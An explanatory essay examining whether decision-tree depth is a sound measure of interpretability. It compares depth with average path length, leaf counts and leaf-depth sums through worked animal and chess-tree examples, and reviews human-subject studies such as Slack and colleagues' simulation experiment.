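# Tree depth as a measure of interpretability

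## What does the depth of a decision tree count?

A decision tree is a classifier made of branching yes-or-no questions. To classify a case, a person or program answers the question at the top, follows the branch for that answer to the next question, and continues until a branch ends in a prediction. The depth of the tree is the largest number of questions on any path from the top to a prediction.

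Machine-learning researchers fit decision trees to tables of data, such as medical records, and value them because a reader can see how a prediction was made. Many also use depth to measure how easily a reader can do this, and count shallower trees as more interpretable. *Literati* (2026), which presents a method for learning trees, describes their interpretability as highly sensitive to the depth of the decision paths and the number of end points. These are different counts, and there are several others. They can rank the same two trees in opposite orders, so each needs a clear definition first.

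### A tree that sorts animals

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues tested people on trees that sort animals into classes such as mammal, bird and fish. This section uses a smaller, made-up tree of the same kind. Its first question is whether the animal has a backbone. If so, the next question is whether it gives milk; if not, whether it has six legs. The table lists the six places where an animal can end up and shows how 100 imaginary animals are distributed among them.

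| End point | Answers on the way | Questions | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal | backbone, milk | 2 | 40 |
| Bird | backbone, no milk, feathers | 3 | 20 |
| Fish | backbone, no milk, no feathers, fins | 4 | 15 |
| Reptile | backbone, no milk, no feathers, no fins | 4 | 5 |
| Insect | no backbone, six legs | 2 | 10 |
| Mollusc | no backbone, not six legs | 2 | 10 |

The tree classifies a crow as a bird after three questions, because the crow has a backbone, gives no milk, and has feathers. The questions about fins and legs never come up. A frog also has a backbone and gives no milk, but it has neither feathers nor fins, so the tree classifies it as a reptile. That is wrong, but none of the counts below depends on whether a prediction is right.

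### The counts and their formulas

Each question is a *test*, a function t(x) that takes a case x and returns yes or no. In trees for numerical data, the usual test is "feature i of x is at most τ", where τ is a fixed threshold. The first test is the *root* and each end point is a *leaf*. We write d(ℓ) for the number of tests on the path from the root to leaf ℓ, and ℓ(x) for the leaf that case x reaches. The *path length* of x is d(ℓ(x)), which is 3 for the crow.

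*Depth* is the longest path length in the tree: D = max d(ℓ), taken over all leaves. The animal tree has depth 4, which is the path length of the fish and reptile leaves. Counting the tests on a path gives the same number as counting the lines between boxes in a drawing of the tree, which is the convention in *On Learning and Testing Decision Tree* (2021). Counting the boxes gives one more, since the leaf is also a box. *STOP* (2026), which applies tree measures to the reasoning of language models, has a path length of each kind, so depths reported in different papers may differ by one even for the same tree.

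*Average path length* is the mean number of tests per case, A = Σ p(ℓ)·d(ℓ), where p(ℓ) is the share of cases that reach leaf ℓ. With N recorded cases, this is (1/N) Σ d(ℓ(x)), summed over the cases. *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) computes it this way. For the 100 animals, it is (40·2 + 20·3 + 15·4 + 5·4 + 10·2 + 10·2)/100 = 2.6.

You can also calculate A by adding up the shares of cases that reach each test, because each test adds one question for every case that reaches it. All the animals reach the backbone test, 80 per cent reach the milk test, 40 per cent reach the feathers test, and 20 per cent reach each of the fins and legs tests, so A = 1 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.6. *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (Moakhar, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) gives both forms of the calculation.

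Average path length depends on the cases as well as the tree. For the same six-leaf tree, the average rises to 3.8 when the cases are an aquarium's 90 fish and 10 molluscs, but the depth is still 4.

The *number of leaves*, L, is the number of tests plus one, because a tree with no tests is a single leaf and each new test replaces one leaf with two. The animal tree has five tests and six leaves. The *sum of leaf depths*, also called the *Sackin index*, is S = Σ d(ℓ), which for the animal tree is 2 + 3 + 4 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 17. Piltaver and colleagues propose a weighted version, Σ w(ℓ)·d(ℓ). It equals the sum of leaf depths when every weight is 1, and the average path length when each leaf's weight is its share of cases.

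Decision trees are closely related to rule lists and rule sets. A *rule list* is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits determines the prediction. A *rule set* is an unordered collection of such rules. *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) points out that explaining a prediction from a list also requires explaining why the earlier rules did not apply, while in a set two rules may contradict each other or no rule may apply.

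### How many leaves can a tree of a given depth have?

A binary tree of depth d has between d + 1 and 2^d leaves, a range that widens quickly as d grows. The upper limit holds because each further level of tests can at most double the number of leaves. The lower limit holds because each of the d tests on the longest path has a second branch that leads off the path and ends in at least one leaf. Together with the leaf at the end of the path, that makes at least d + 1.

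Both extremes appear in research. The full trees of depth 4, 6 and 8 in *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* (2024) have 16, 64 and 256 leaves. At the thin extreme, *Impossibility of Depth Reduction in Explainable Clustering* (Deng, Karthik C. S. and colleagues, 2023) constructs points in the plane that a tree of depth k − 1, the maximum for a tree with k leaves, can sort into k clusters as well as any method could. The error of shallower trees on these points has no upper limit.

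So a tree of depth 6 can have 7 leaves and 6 tests, or 64 leaves and 63 tests.

The number of leaves also limits the depth. A tree with L leaves has a depth of at least log₂ L, rounded up, and at most L − 1. A tree with eight leaves can have a depth from 3 to 7.

### Two trees with eight leaves

The trees at the two extremes both have eight leaves and therefore seven tests. In the balanced tree, every leaf sits below three tests, so the depth and the average path length are both 3, whatever the cases are.

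The one-sided tree is a chain of seven tests. For each of the first six, one answer leads to a leaf and the other leads to the next test. Both answers to the seventh test lead to leaves. The leaves are at depths 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 7, so the tree has depth 7. Suppose that 128 cases enter the tree, and that each test sends half of the cases that reach it to a leaf, except the last, which sends all the remaining cases to leaves.

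| Tests taken | Cases that stop there | Tests used by those cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 32 | 64 |
| 3 | 16 | 48 |
| 4 | 8 | 32 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 7 | 2 | 14 |
| Total | 128 | 254 |

The average path length is 254/128 = 127/64, or about 1.98 tests. The other method gives the same answer: 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/64 = 127/64.

Measured by depth, the one-sided tree is more than twice as burdensome as the balanced one, but its average path is about a third shorter. Of the 128 cases, 96 need fewer tests than in the balanced tree, 16 need the same number, and 16 need more. Someone working through all 128 cases would save 130 tests by using the one-sided tree, though a few cases would take much longer.

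The gap between depth and average path length grows without limit as the chain gets longer. Moakhar and colleagues show that under the same halving assumption the average stays below 2, however many tests the chain contains. A one-sided tree of depth 100 would still settle a typical case in about two tests. The difference matters to their theorem, which limits the size of the trees that a greedy learner builds, meaning one that picks the best-looking test at each point without looking further ahead. The limit is exponential in depth times average path length. For a chain of n tests that product is at most 2n, whereas depth squared would be n².

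The one-sided tree's lower average depends heavily on the halving assumption. If the cases are spread evenly over the eight leaves instead, it averages 35/8, or about 4.4 tests, compared with 3 for the balanced tree. More generally, if each test before the last settles a share q of the cases that reach it, the average is (1 − (1 − q)^7)/q, which is below 3 only when q is more than roughly 0.31.

To some extent, real learning methods do produce trees with a large maximum depth but a much smaller average path length. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) recounts a 1995 experiment in which Murthy and Salzberg generated artificial data from known trees and had a greedy learner reconstruct them. The learner's trees had an average path length very close to that of the originals, but about twice the maximum depth. Judging by depth alone would therefore make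 greedy learning look bad at recovering simple trees, even though a typical case needs almost the same number of tests in the learned trees as in the originals.

A results table might also use "average depth" for either of two measures. Moakhar and colleagues use it for average path length, which gives more weight to leaves that more samples reach. *Interpretable Clustering Ensemble* (2025) assesses interpretability by maximum depth and by the average depth of the leaf nodes. If every leaf counts equally in that average, it is S/L, the sum of leaf depths divided by the number of leaves. For the one-sided tree, S/L is about 4.4 and average path length is 1.98, so the balanced tree is shallower by S/L but deeper by average path length.

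### One prediction or the whole tree

These disagreements arise because a reader might want to check one prediction or inspect the whole tree. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, distinguish local from global complexity. Local complexity is the number of conditions someone has to check along the path to one prediction. Global complexity is the complexity of the whole tree, which matters to anyone who wants to inspect everything the model might do. Their example is a tree of depth 3 that diagnoses Covid-19 from lung capacity and the carbon monoxide in a patient's breath. One patient reaches a leaf after two tests, so the local complexity for that patient is two, however large the rest of the tree is.

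Guidotti and colleagues list depth as a global measure, alongside the number of nodes and the number of leaves, but it is better understood as a worst-case local count. Computing depth requires the whole tree, but the result is the length of the longest path a single case can follow, and they use it as the upper limit on local complexity. The 7-leaf and 64-leaf trees of depth 6 both need at most six tests for one prediction, but someone reading the whole model has about ten times as many tests to read in the second.

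The number of leaves is a global measure, since each leaf amounts to one if-then rule. So is the sum of leaf depths, S, which is the total number of conditions if every leaf is written out as a separate rule. Here are the two eight-leaf trees again, with the burden that each count measures.

| Count | Balanced | One-sided | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 3 | 7 | One prediction, at worst |
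| Average path length | 3 | 1.98 | One prediction, on average |
| Number of leaves | 8 | 8 | Whole tree, in rules |
| Sum of leaf depths | 24 | 35 | Whole tree, in conditions |

None of these counts notices when a path tests the same attribute twice; *explanation size*, the number of distinct attributes on a path, does.

Researchers choose a count to suit their purpose. Wu and colleagues wanted models with high simulatability, the degree to which a person can work out a model's output by hand in reasonable time, so they used average path length. They rejected the total number of nodes because it might penalise an accurate tree that handles most cases quickly and needs complex logic only for a few outliers. Van der Linden and colleagues compared whole trees from different learning methods and used the number of leaves as a proxy for interpretability.

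Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction*, report both the average number of steps per case and the number of leaves, and warn that neither alone establishes that people can interpret a tree. Their method allows a node to have three or four branches instead of two, so a tree of depth d can have more than 2^d leaves. Over 21 datasets, with depth capped at 4, their trees averaged 2.95 steps per case and 20.6 leaves. CART, a classic greedy learner of binary trees, averaged 3.42 steps and 10.3 leaves. The new trees are therefore quicker to follow for one case but twice as large to read in full. On one dataset they averaged 77 leaves, while a binary tree of depth 4 can have at most 16.

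Part of that contrast comes from counting a four-way split as a single step, but path length and leaf count can also rank binary trees in opposite orders. On the same datasets, GradTree, which learns binary trees by gradient descent, averaged 3.30 tests and 11.5 leaves. Its trees had slightly shorter paths than CART's but slightly more leaves.

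## Why should fewer tests make a classifier easier to understand?

A tree's depth is the largest number of tests it can apply to any one case. Using depth to measure interpretability requires an argument that fewer tests make a tree easier to understand, and researchers who use it this way often give only part of that argument. The full argument follows.

1. To understand a model, a person must be able to work out its output by hand.
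2. For a decision tree, that work amounts to one test per level, so it never exceeds the depth.
3. A person can manage only so many tests.
4. Therefore depth limits how hard a tree is to understand, and past a certain depth nobody can understand it.

The argument that fewer tests make a classifier easier to understand has some merit. It explains why trees are considered easier to understand than large neural networks, which can need millions of multiplications for one prediction, and it gives researchers something they can count. But every premise needs qualifying, and the usual support for a limit on tests comes from psychological research on a different task.

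### What simulatability requires

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) is the standard statement of the idea that understanding a model means being able to work out its output by hand. Lipton objected that papers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant, and distinguished several possible meanings, including simulatability. In the strictest sense, a model is simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once. In Lipton's more practical version, a person can take the input and the model's parameters and go through every calculation that leads to the prediction in reasonable time.

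Carrying out a calculation step by step and holding all of it in mind at once are different abilities. For example, anyone who has learned long multiplication can multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper, but hardly anyone can hold the whole calculation in mind.

The difference between the size of a model and the work needed for one prediction is especially large for trees. Lipton points out that the total number of nodes in a tree may grow much faster than the length of the path from root to leaf, and suggests that simulatability may therefore have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for one prediction. If a reader needs five seconds per test, one prediction in a full tree of depth 20 takes 100 seconds, while going through all 1,048,575 tests takes about 61 days of continuous reading.

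Depth tracks only the computation for one prediction, though it also limits the size of the tree. A tree of depth 4 can have at most 16 leaves, which is low enough to be a useful limit. At depth 20 the limit is about a million leaves, which rules out very little.

What counts as reasonable time is subjective, although Lipton thinks human cognition is limited enough that the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude. That range is little help to someone choosing between a depth of 4 and a depth of 6. Whatever the limit is, a large enough model of any family will exceed it. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule-based systems or decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, and suggests that a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. On this view, it is a mistake to call a model interpretable because it is a tree. Reporting the depth of the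 particular tree is at least an improvement.

Lipton makes simulation a requirement for full understanding, which does not imply that a person who can simulate a model fully understands it. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, quote Lipton's definition but then describe small trees as easy to simulate "and thus understand", which treats simulation as sufficient. A very deep tree may fail Lipton's requirement, but a shallow tree that meets it is not necessarily understood.

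The requirement may also be too strong. Lipton retells the case of a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia that assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. A doctor who learns of it knows something important about the model, including why it would be dangerous to let it decide who gets treated, without having to work out a single prediction. So the first premise is defensible for full understanding, but much useful understanding is partial.

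Classifying an example with a tree takes at most one test per level, by the definition of depth, but depth measures effort only if the tests are about equally easy. Lipton treats this separately as *decomposability*, which means that each part of a model has an intuitive explanation. A node that picks out patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150 has such an explanation, while a node that tests whether an anonymous feature 17 is at most 0.32 does not, although anyone with the numbers in front of them can answer either question at a glance. A tree of depth 3 made of such anonymous tests would be trivial to simulate, but the reader would learn almost nothing from it.

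### Chess trees that experts could not follow

The idea that people should be able to check a machine's rules is much older than Lipton's paper. In the early 1980s it guided work at the University of Edinburgh connected with the artificial intelligence researcher Donald Michie. In a doctoral thesis from that work, *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, Shapiro (1983) asks for "brain-compatible" rules, which a person can both understand and check by applying them mentally to any given case. Shapiro thought that some programs of the day failed the first criterion and almost all failed the second. The argument from depth tends to combine these two criteria.

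Shapiro illustrates the practical worry with Hoogovens, a Dutch steel mill that installed a highly automated control system. In 1975, after the installation, productivity dropped abruptly and fell below that of plants with traditional controls. The operators did not fully understand how the system's programs worked, so they waited until something was clearly going wrong and then stepped in too late.

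Shapiro's main experiment used a chess ending in which White has a king and a pawn one step from promotion, and Black has a king and a rook. With White to move, there are 209,718 legal positions, and the task is to decide whether White wins. Shapiro used ID3, a program J. R. Quinlan had developed to build decision trees from examples. In one set of runs, ID3 worked from a complete database and could use all 36 basic attributes at once. It produced 50 trees that classified every position correctly, averaging about 96 nodes each, including leaves. Shapiro ranked this approach as poor for brain-compatibility. Michie later described a chess tree that ID3 had derived from a complete set of positions as correct, efficient and completely incomprehensible to chess experts.

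In the other approach, structured induction, a chess expert broke the problem into smaller, named problems, and ID3 then learned a small tree for each. The final version also classified every position correctly, and Shapiro ranked the approach as excellent. Each of the eight trees below the top level is a chain of four to seven tests, much like the one-sided tree in the previous section. Some of the tests are the results of other chains. For example, one tree uses five questions to decide whether Black can exploit a delay to the pawn's promotion. For each question, the table gives the number of basic tests on the longest path through the chains that answer it.

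| Can Black benefit from… | Basic tests, at most |
|---|---|
| a threat of checkmate? | 5 |
| the white king standing on the promotion square? | 4 |
| the white king being in check? | 11 |
| a double attack? | 11 |
| a hidden check? | 1 |
| Total | 32 |

The longest path in each of the two trees has 11 basic tests, because one test in each tree stands for a further chain of tests. The tree for the king in check has seven tests, one of which stands for a chain of five, so its longest path has 6 + 5 = 11. The tree for double attacks has six tests, one of which stands for a chain of six, so its longest path has 5 + 6 = 11.

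This tree has depth 5 as Shapiro presents it, and depth 32 if someone writes the lower trees out in full. (No position could take that longest path, because one test on it needs the white king to be on the corner square a8 and a later one needs it to be elsewhere.) Both versions make the same predictions and apply the basic tests in the same order. The depth depends on whether a reader accepts "Black can benefit from a double attack" as a single test.

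The other counts do not explain Shapiro's ranking either. The eight lower trees have 97 nodes between them, so the structured solution as a whole is at least as large as the average unstructured tree. The unstructured trees also used 15.5 per cent fewer computing resources on average, by a measure that combines memory and processing time, but Shapiro thought this a small sacrifice for understandability. In the structured version, an expert had chosen the intermediate steps, and those choices carried a lot of information. Shapiro needed only 61 training examples for the structured solution, but the unstructured trees that ID3 learned from the same examples were right on only 72 per cent of positions.

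A defender of depth can reply that the structured solution is a stack of shallow trees, as the argument recommends. I think this reply is partly right, but it holds only for a reader who already understands what each named step means. The ranking is also Shapiro's own, so it is weak evidence of how much easier other people would find the structured version.

Shapiro found a clear use for following a path. At Michie's suggestion, the program could print each question and its answer as it classified a position. After an expert had trained the rule, a check against the full database showed that it still misclassified 15 of the 209,718 positions. Correcting these errors with the printed commentary took two hours, whereas errors of comparable subtlety had previously taken about twenty times as long. Shapiro also found two positions in which White was already checkmated. The rule correctly classed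 them as not won, but it did so based on other tests. This counted as a fault because the commentary was supposed to explain the decisions.

In *Simplifying Decision Trees*, Quinlan accepts that learned trees are accurate and efficient but says they are often too complex for experts to understand, and compares four ways of simplifying them. Quinlan's *Generating Production Rules from Decision Trees* (1987) replaces the tree with a small set of if-then rules. The method generalises the individual rules from the tree, then refines the set as a whole. The result is usually simpler than the original tree and more accurate on new cases. *Comparing Tree-Simplification Procedures* (1997) still lists users' difficulty in understanding trees as a limit on their practical value. It attributes this difficulty to the trees' size and complexity, which involve more than the length of the longest path.

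### Does human memory set a limit?

The usual explanation for why a person can manage only so many tests is memory. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the number of items people can hold in mind at about seven, plus or minus two. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) note in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* that psychologists have defined the limits of human capacity by counts of this kind. A later article, *The Magical Mystery Four*, gives a lower figure of three to five meaningful items for the central memory store in young adults. If every test on a path took up one place in memory, these figures would suggest a maximum depth somewhere between three and nine.

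But following a path on paper does not use memory in this way. In the animal tree from the previous section, someone classifying a crow answers the question about milk, moves to the question about feathers, and can then forget about milk, because their place in the tree already records the answer. They only need to remember the current node, whether the tree has a depth of 4 or 40.

Longer paths take more time to follow and give the reader more chances to make a mistake. If a reader gets each test wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of following d tests without a mistake is 0.99^d. That is 94 per cent for 6 tests and 82 per cent for 20. This is a good reason to prefer short paths, but the chance falls gradually, with no sudden drop at seven tests.

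Stating the reason for a prediction requires more memory. The tree classifies a trout as a fish because the trout has a backbone, gives no milk, has no feathers and has fins. A case at the bottom of the seven-test chain has seven such conditions. A doctor judging whether a combination of conditions makes medical sense has to consider them together, so memory limits matter somewhat here.

The number of conditions is only a rough guide to the number of items a reader must hold in mind. "Older than 20" and "at most 35" merge into a single age range. A chess player can treat a double attack as one familiar idea, although Shapiro's solution takes up to 11 tests to establish that Black can benefit from one. A beginner might have to hold many of those tests in mind separately.

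Shapiro's demand for mental checking seems to imply that the reader works without pen and paper. If so, the reader also has to remember the tree itself, and depth is a poor measure of how much there is to remember.

A low limit does apply to variables that interact, according to one experiment. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), psychologists asked people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the values of others. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and people did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. The psychologists concluded that four variables are at the limit of what people can process.

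The task behind this result required people to consider all the variables together, and they could not readily break it into smaller problems. A decision tree already breaks the problem into smaller ones, so the result does not establish a limit of four tests. It is more relevant to someone who wants to see how four attributes jointly affect the prediction across the whole tree. Four yes-or-no attributes have 16 combinations, and a full tree of depth 4 can give each combination its own leaf. A reader can trace one case through that tree in four easy steps, but may find it close to impossible to grasp the joint effect of the attributes.

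### How papers justify a depth limit

Recent papers use these ideas to defend a limit on depth, but the number they choose often has a different basis.

Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek (2024) argue in *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* that a tree's depth must be low if the rule at each leaf is to remain comprehensible. They cite Feldman (2000), which they summarise as showing that people can understand logical rules with a Boolean complexity of up to five to nine, depending on ability. A rule's *Boolean complexity* is the length of the shortest formula equivalent to it, usually counted in literals (features or their negations).

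This supports a depth limit for a single leaf, because the rule for a leaf at depth d has at most d literals, but it does not carry over to the whole tree. An example is a tree that tests whether an odd number of features are present. For two features, a and b, the shortest formula is "(a and not b) or (b and not a)", which has four literals. For four features, each of those literals becomes a four-literal formula about a pair of features. The result has 16 literals, and no formula in "and", "or" and "not" is shorter. The tree has depth 4, so the rule for each leaf has only four literals and is within the range, but the concept that the whole tree represents needs 16, which is far outside it.

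In their experiments, Nemecek and colleagues limit depth to four, which is lower than any depth in Feldman's range. They say they chose four because a tree of this depth fits on a sheet of A4, and because deeper trees would split the data into parts too small to train the additional models attached to the leaves. Only the first reason concerns readers, and it is really about size, since the entire tree, with up to 16 leaves, has to fit on the page.

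They also do not think a short rule is enough. In one of their trees, trained on records of criminal defendants, a leaf predicts that people under 23 with up to three prior counts will reoffend within two years. The rule is easy to understand, but on new data only 60 per cent of the defendants who fitted it reoffended in that time.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compare 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They limit ordinary decision trees to a depth of 6 and, following Lipton's categories, say that limiting depth ensures simulatability. They justify the limit by saying that deeper trees would typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes, which is again a concern about size. However, a full tree of depth 6 has 127 nodes, while a tree of depth 30 can have as few as 61.

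Billa and colleagues did not need a depth limit to keep their classification trees from reaching thousands of nodes, because they also required every leaf to contain at least 1 per cent of the training cases. That allows at most 100 leaves, and so at most 199 nodes, at any depth. Their regression trees, which predict numbers instead of classes, had no such minimum, so the concern about thousands of nodes is more reasonable there. When they compare two methods of learning trees, they count nodes, not depth. They acknowledge that node count and depth are stand-ins for interpretability, and say they did not try to quantify interpretability itself because no universally accepted measure exists.

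Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) appeal to memory more explicitly in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, a paper about game-playing agents. They set out to measure the simulatability of an agent's top-level rules "without human studies", partly by their average path length. The rules need an average of 2.5 to 3 checks per decision, which they describe as well within the limits of human working memory, citing Miller's seven plus or minus two.

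The number of checks and Miller's figure measure different things. A reader makes the checks one after another and can forget each before making the next, while Miller's figure counts the items a person holds in mind at once. Even if the comparison were sound, three checks would leave little margin under the later estimate of three to five items. Three checks may well be easy for almost anyone, but that is a claim about what people can do, and Emunds and colleagues leave a study of whether people understand their agents to future work.

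## Do people make more mistakes as the number of tests grows?

If every test carries a small risk of error, people should get more predictions wrong on longer paths. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) looked for this effect by asking 1,000 people recruited online to run classifiers by hand.

Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and answers yes if the total is high enough. A neural network does several sums of this kind and feeds the results into further sums. Participants first computed the model's output for a given input. The researchers then changed one number in the input slightly and asked for the new output.

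Slack and colleagues think a model should not count as interpretable, even for single predictions, unless people can do at least these two tasks. They give the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score from a program. The lawyer may want to check that the program calculated the score correctly, and then argue that a small change in the client's details would have changed it.

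The four datasets were artificial, with features labelled only by letters, so nobody could answer from knowledge of the subject. Two had two features, one had three and one had five. All were simple enough for each type of model to classify the test cases perfectly. The researchers had also planned a dataset with ten features, but dropped it after pilot studies showed how long the work took. They analysed the answers of 930 people, who had all solved a simple addition problem and confirmed that they had really tried.

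| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

People did better with trees than with logistic regression or the neural network on both tasks, by margins far too large to be due to chance. They did not do significantly better with logistic regression than with the network on the first task, but they did on the second, where people using the network did no better than guessing.

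### How much of the score is guessing?

These percentages look better than they are because all the answers were yes or no. Half of the correct answers were yes, and the small change to the input altered the correct answer half of the time, so someone who guessed throughout would get 50 per cent on each task and 25 per cent on both together.

One can roughly correct for guessing by assuming that some people work out the answer and the rest guess. If a share k work it out, the expected score is s = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2s − 1. On the first task, that gives 54 per cent for trees, 27 per cent for logistic regression and 20 per cent for neural networks. Someone who takes a wrong turn in a tree is much like a guesser, because the leaf they reach may still hold the right answer.

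So perhaps only a little over half of the participants traced the tree correctly. With an error rate of 1 per cent per test, far more would have succeeded, even on a path of ten tests. Either people made mistakes on single tests much more often than that, or some never understood how to use the diagram. Mistakes on single tests would accumulate along a path, but people who misread the whole diagram might do just as badly on a short path. To distinguish between these explanations, we need to know how accuracy changed with path length.

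### Counting operations

Slack and colleagues wanted a measure of effort that would work for all three types of model, so they counted the basic operations a computer performs when it classifies an input. They wrote a simple version of each model in Python and recorded every arithmetic and true-or-false step as it ran.

In their example tree, an input that reaches a leaf at depth 5 takes 17 operations, and one that reaches a leaf at depth 10 takes 32. At each test, the program reads a value from memory, checks whether it has arrived at a leaf, and chooses a branch. That makes three operations per test, and there are two more at the end of the path. For a leaf ℓ at depth d(ℓ), the count is therefore

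operations = 3·d(ℓ) + 2,

which gives 17 when d(ℓ) is 5 and 32 when it is 10.

For trees, then, the operation count is just path length in different units.

Slack and colleagues preregistered the prediction that people would take longer and make more mistakes as the operation count rose. The prediction about mistakes was uncertain because Lage and colleagues had found that more complex rule sets slowed people down without significantly affecting their accuracy. In the new experiment, people took longer at higher operation counts for all three types of model. Their accuracy fell clearly for trees on both tasks, but showed no clear trend for logistic regression or neural networks.

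So people did make more mistakes on longer paths through a tree. Slack and colleagues show this trend in a scatter plot but give no slope or significance test, so we don't know how much accuracy fell with each extra test. Each point on the plot is the average for everyone who received the same input. There were eight inputs for each of the four trees, but a fault in the survey lost two of the 32. The remaining 30 inputs were divided among 930 people, or about 31 people per input, which gives each average a standard error of roughly 7.5 percentage points. Any single point is therefore weak evidence, and the support for the trend comes from the overall pattern.

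Other things changed along with path length. Datasets with more features led to higher operation counts, so the people with the longest paths were probably also looking at larger diagrams, with more features to keep apart and more branches where they could lose their place. A fall in accuracy could come from any of these differences. Piltaver and colleagues compared several such measures using their animal trees.

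### Why the count does not carry over to other models

Slack and colleagues suggest that they may have found no trend for logistic regression and neural networks because they tested these models over a narrower range of operation counts. The design also made a trend hard to find, because a logistic regression performs the same operations for every input, and by their count so does a neural network. With four datasets, each of these models can have at most four different counts, whereas a single tree has paths of several lengths.

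Every network also took more operations than any of the regressions, so the experiment cannot show whether people found networks harder because of the extra operations or because of something else about networks.

The paper suggests that people may struggle with models that take more than 100 operations, because participants consistently failed with the largest neural networks. Participants saw no other type of model with that many operations, because it might have taken up too much space on the screen. A path through a tree would need 33 tests to pass 100 operations. Following it would be tedious, but each test is a single comparison, and there is no particular reason to expect people to fail as they did with the neural networks.

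Operations differ in how much work they take a person. Comparing −80 with a threshold counts as one operation, and so does multiplying −218 by 0.2. Checking whether a node is a leaf also counts as one, although a person looking at a diagram can see this without effort.

The page layouts differed as well. The tree was an ordinary flow chart. For the logistic regression, people filled in blanks on a worksheet, then put their total into the formula 1/(1 + 2.7^(−total)), which they were told they could type into Google. The neural network had a similar worksheet for every node, with one page for each layer. Some people spent more than 30 minutes on it.

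For the second task, people with a tree saw the same flow chart again and could trace the new input, while people with the other models saw their earlier working but had no blanks in which to redo it. This probably helps explain why the score for trees stayed the same while the score for networks fell to the level of guessing. Slack and colleagues note that participants spent much less time on the second task, and infer that they were reasoning from their first answer instead of starting again. But people who already know a tree's diagram can also trace a new input quickly.

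The large advantage of trees is therefore partly due to the flow chart. The flow chart is less likely to explain the fall in accuracy on longer paths, because everyone who traced a tree used the same kind of diagram.

Smaller experiments also favour trees over networks, but they add little evidence about the effect of the number of tests. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) gave 15 people a tree, a rule list and a neural network that each controlled a cart with a pole balanced on it. Participants predicted what each model would do in five situations. They were significantly faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both easier to understand and use.

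The network in this comparison was simplified, with weights reduced to two possible values. Participants consistently said they would have given up on the full version when Silva and colleagues showed it to them afterwards. But Silva and colleagues report only times and ratings, not how many predictions were right, and they did not vary the depth of the tree.

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, asked 50 people to trace a tree that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man. They used only one tree, so their results cannot show an effect of depth. The published tree also begins by testing feature 13, but the study's four questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12. A reader could not get past the first test without assuming something about feature 13, such as that its value is zero.

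### Reading a tree and remembering it

Participants in these experiments could look at the tree while they worked. Without it in view, they would also have had to remember it.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Summarization and Exploration of Top Aggregate Query Answers*, tested people in both situations. They compared a decision tree with their own system, which summarises long tables of results as a few patterns. Each row of the table used in the test described a group of film viewers, such as male students in their twenties, and gave the group's average rating for a type of film. Participants saw a group's description without its rating and judged whether the rating was in the top 50, outside the top 50 but at least average, or below average.

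The tree had depth 7. The patterns that participants could use came from the ten leaves that contained mostly top-50 groups. Participants answered six questions with the patterns in view, then six about other groups from memory.

Sixteen people took part, and half of them used the tree's patterns. The table shows how often participants correctly judged whether a group was in the top 50.

| Patterns | In view | From memory |
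|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 79% | 63% |
| The system's own | 85% | 79% |

People using the tree's patterns spent about 26 seconds on each question with the patterns in view, but only 10 seconds when answering from memory. Wen and colleagues suspect that these patterns were so hard to recall that participants soon realised more time would not help. The system's own patterns were simpler because they only listed the values a group had to have, while the tree's patterns could also include inequalities and negations.

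This is suggestive, but the numbers are small. Eight people answered six questions each, so correct answers for the tree fell from 38 out of 48 to 30. The result also depends on the measure. Wen and colleagues also scored how well people separated the groups that were at least average from those below average. On that measure, people did poorly with the tree's patterns even in view (65 per cent), and barely worse from memory (63 per cent). That comparison is somewhat unfair to the tree, which had learned only to pick out the top 50.

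Another part of the experiment compared sets of up to five and up to ten of the system's own patterns. The larger set helped people who could see the patterns, who scored 83 per cent with it and 77 per cent with the smaller set. It seems to have hindered people working from memory, who scored 67 per cent with it and 77 per cent with the smaller set. If the same holds for trees, then for a reader working from memory, the number of leaves should matter more than the length of any one path.

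### When the reader is an AI model

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) points out that experiments with people are hard to run on a large scale, and some researchers now use language models as the readers instead. According to the paper's subtitle, these models can bypass explanations. When they do, a correct prediction is poor evidence that the explanation helped.

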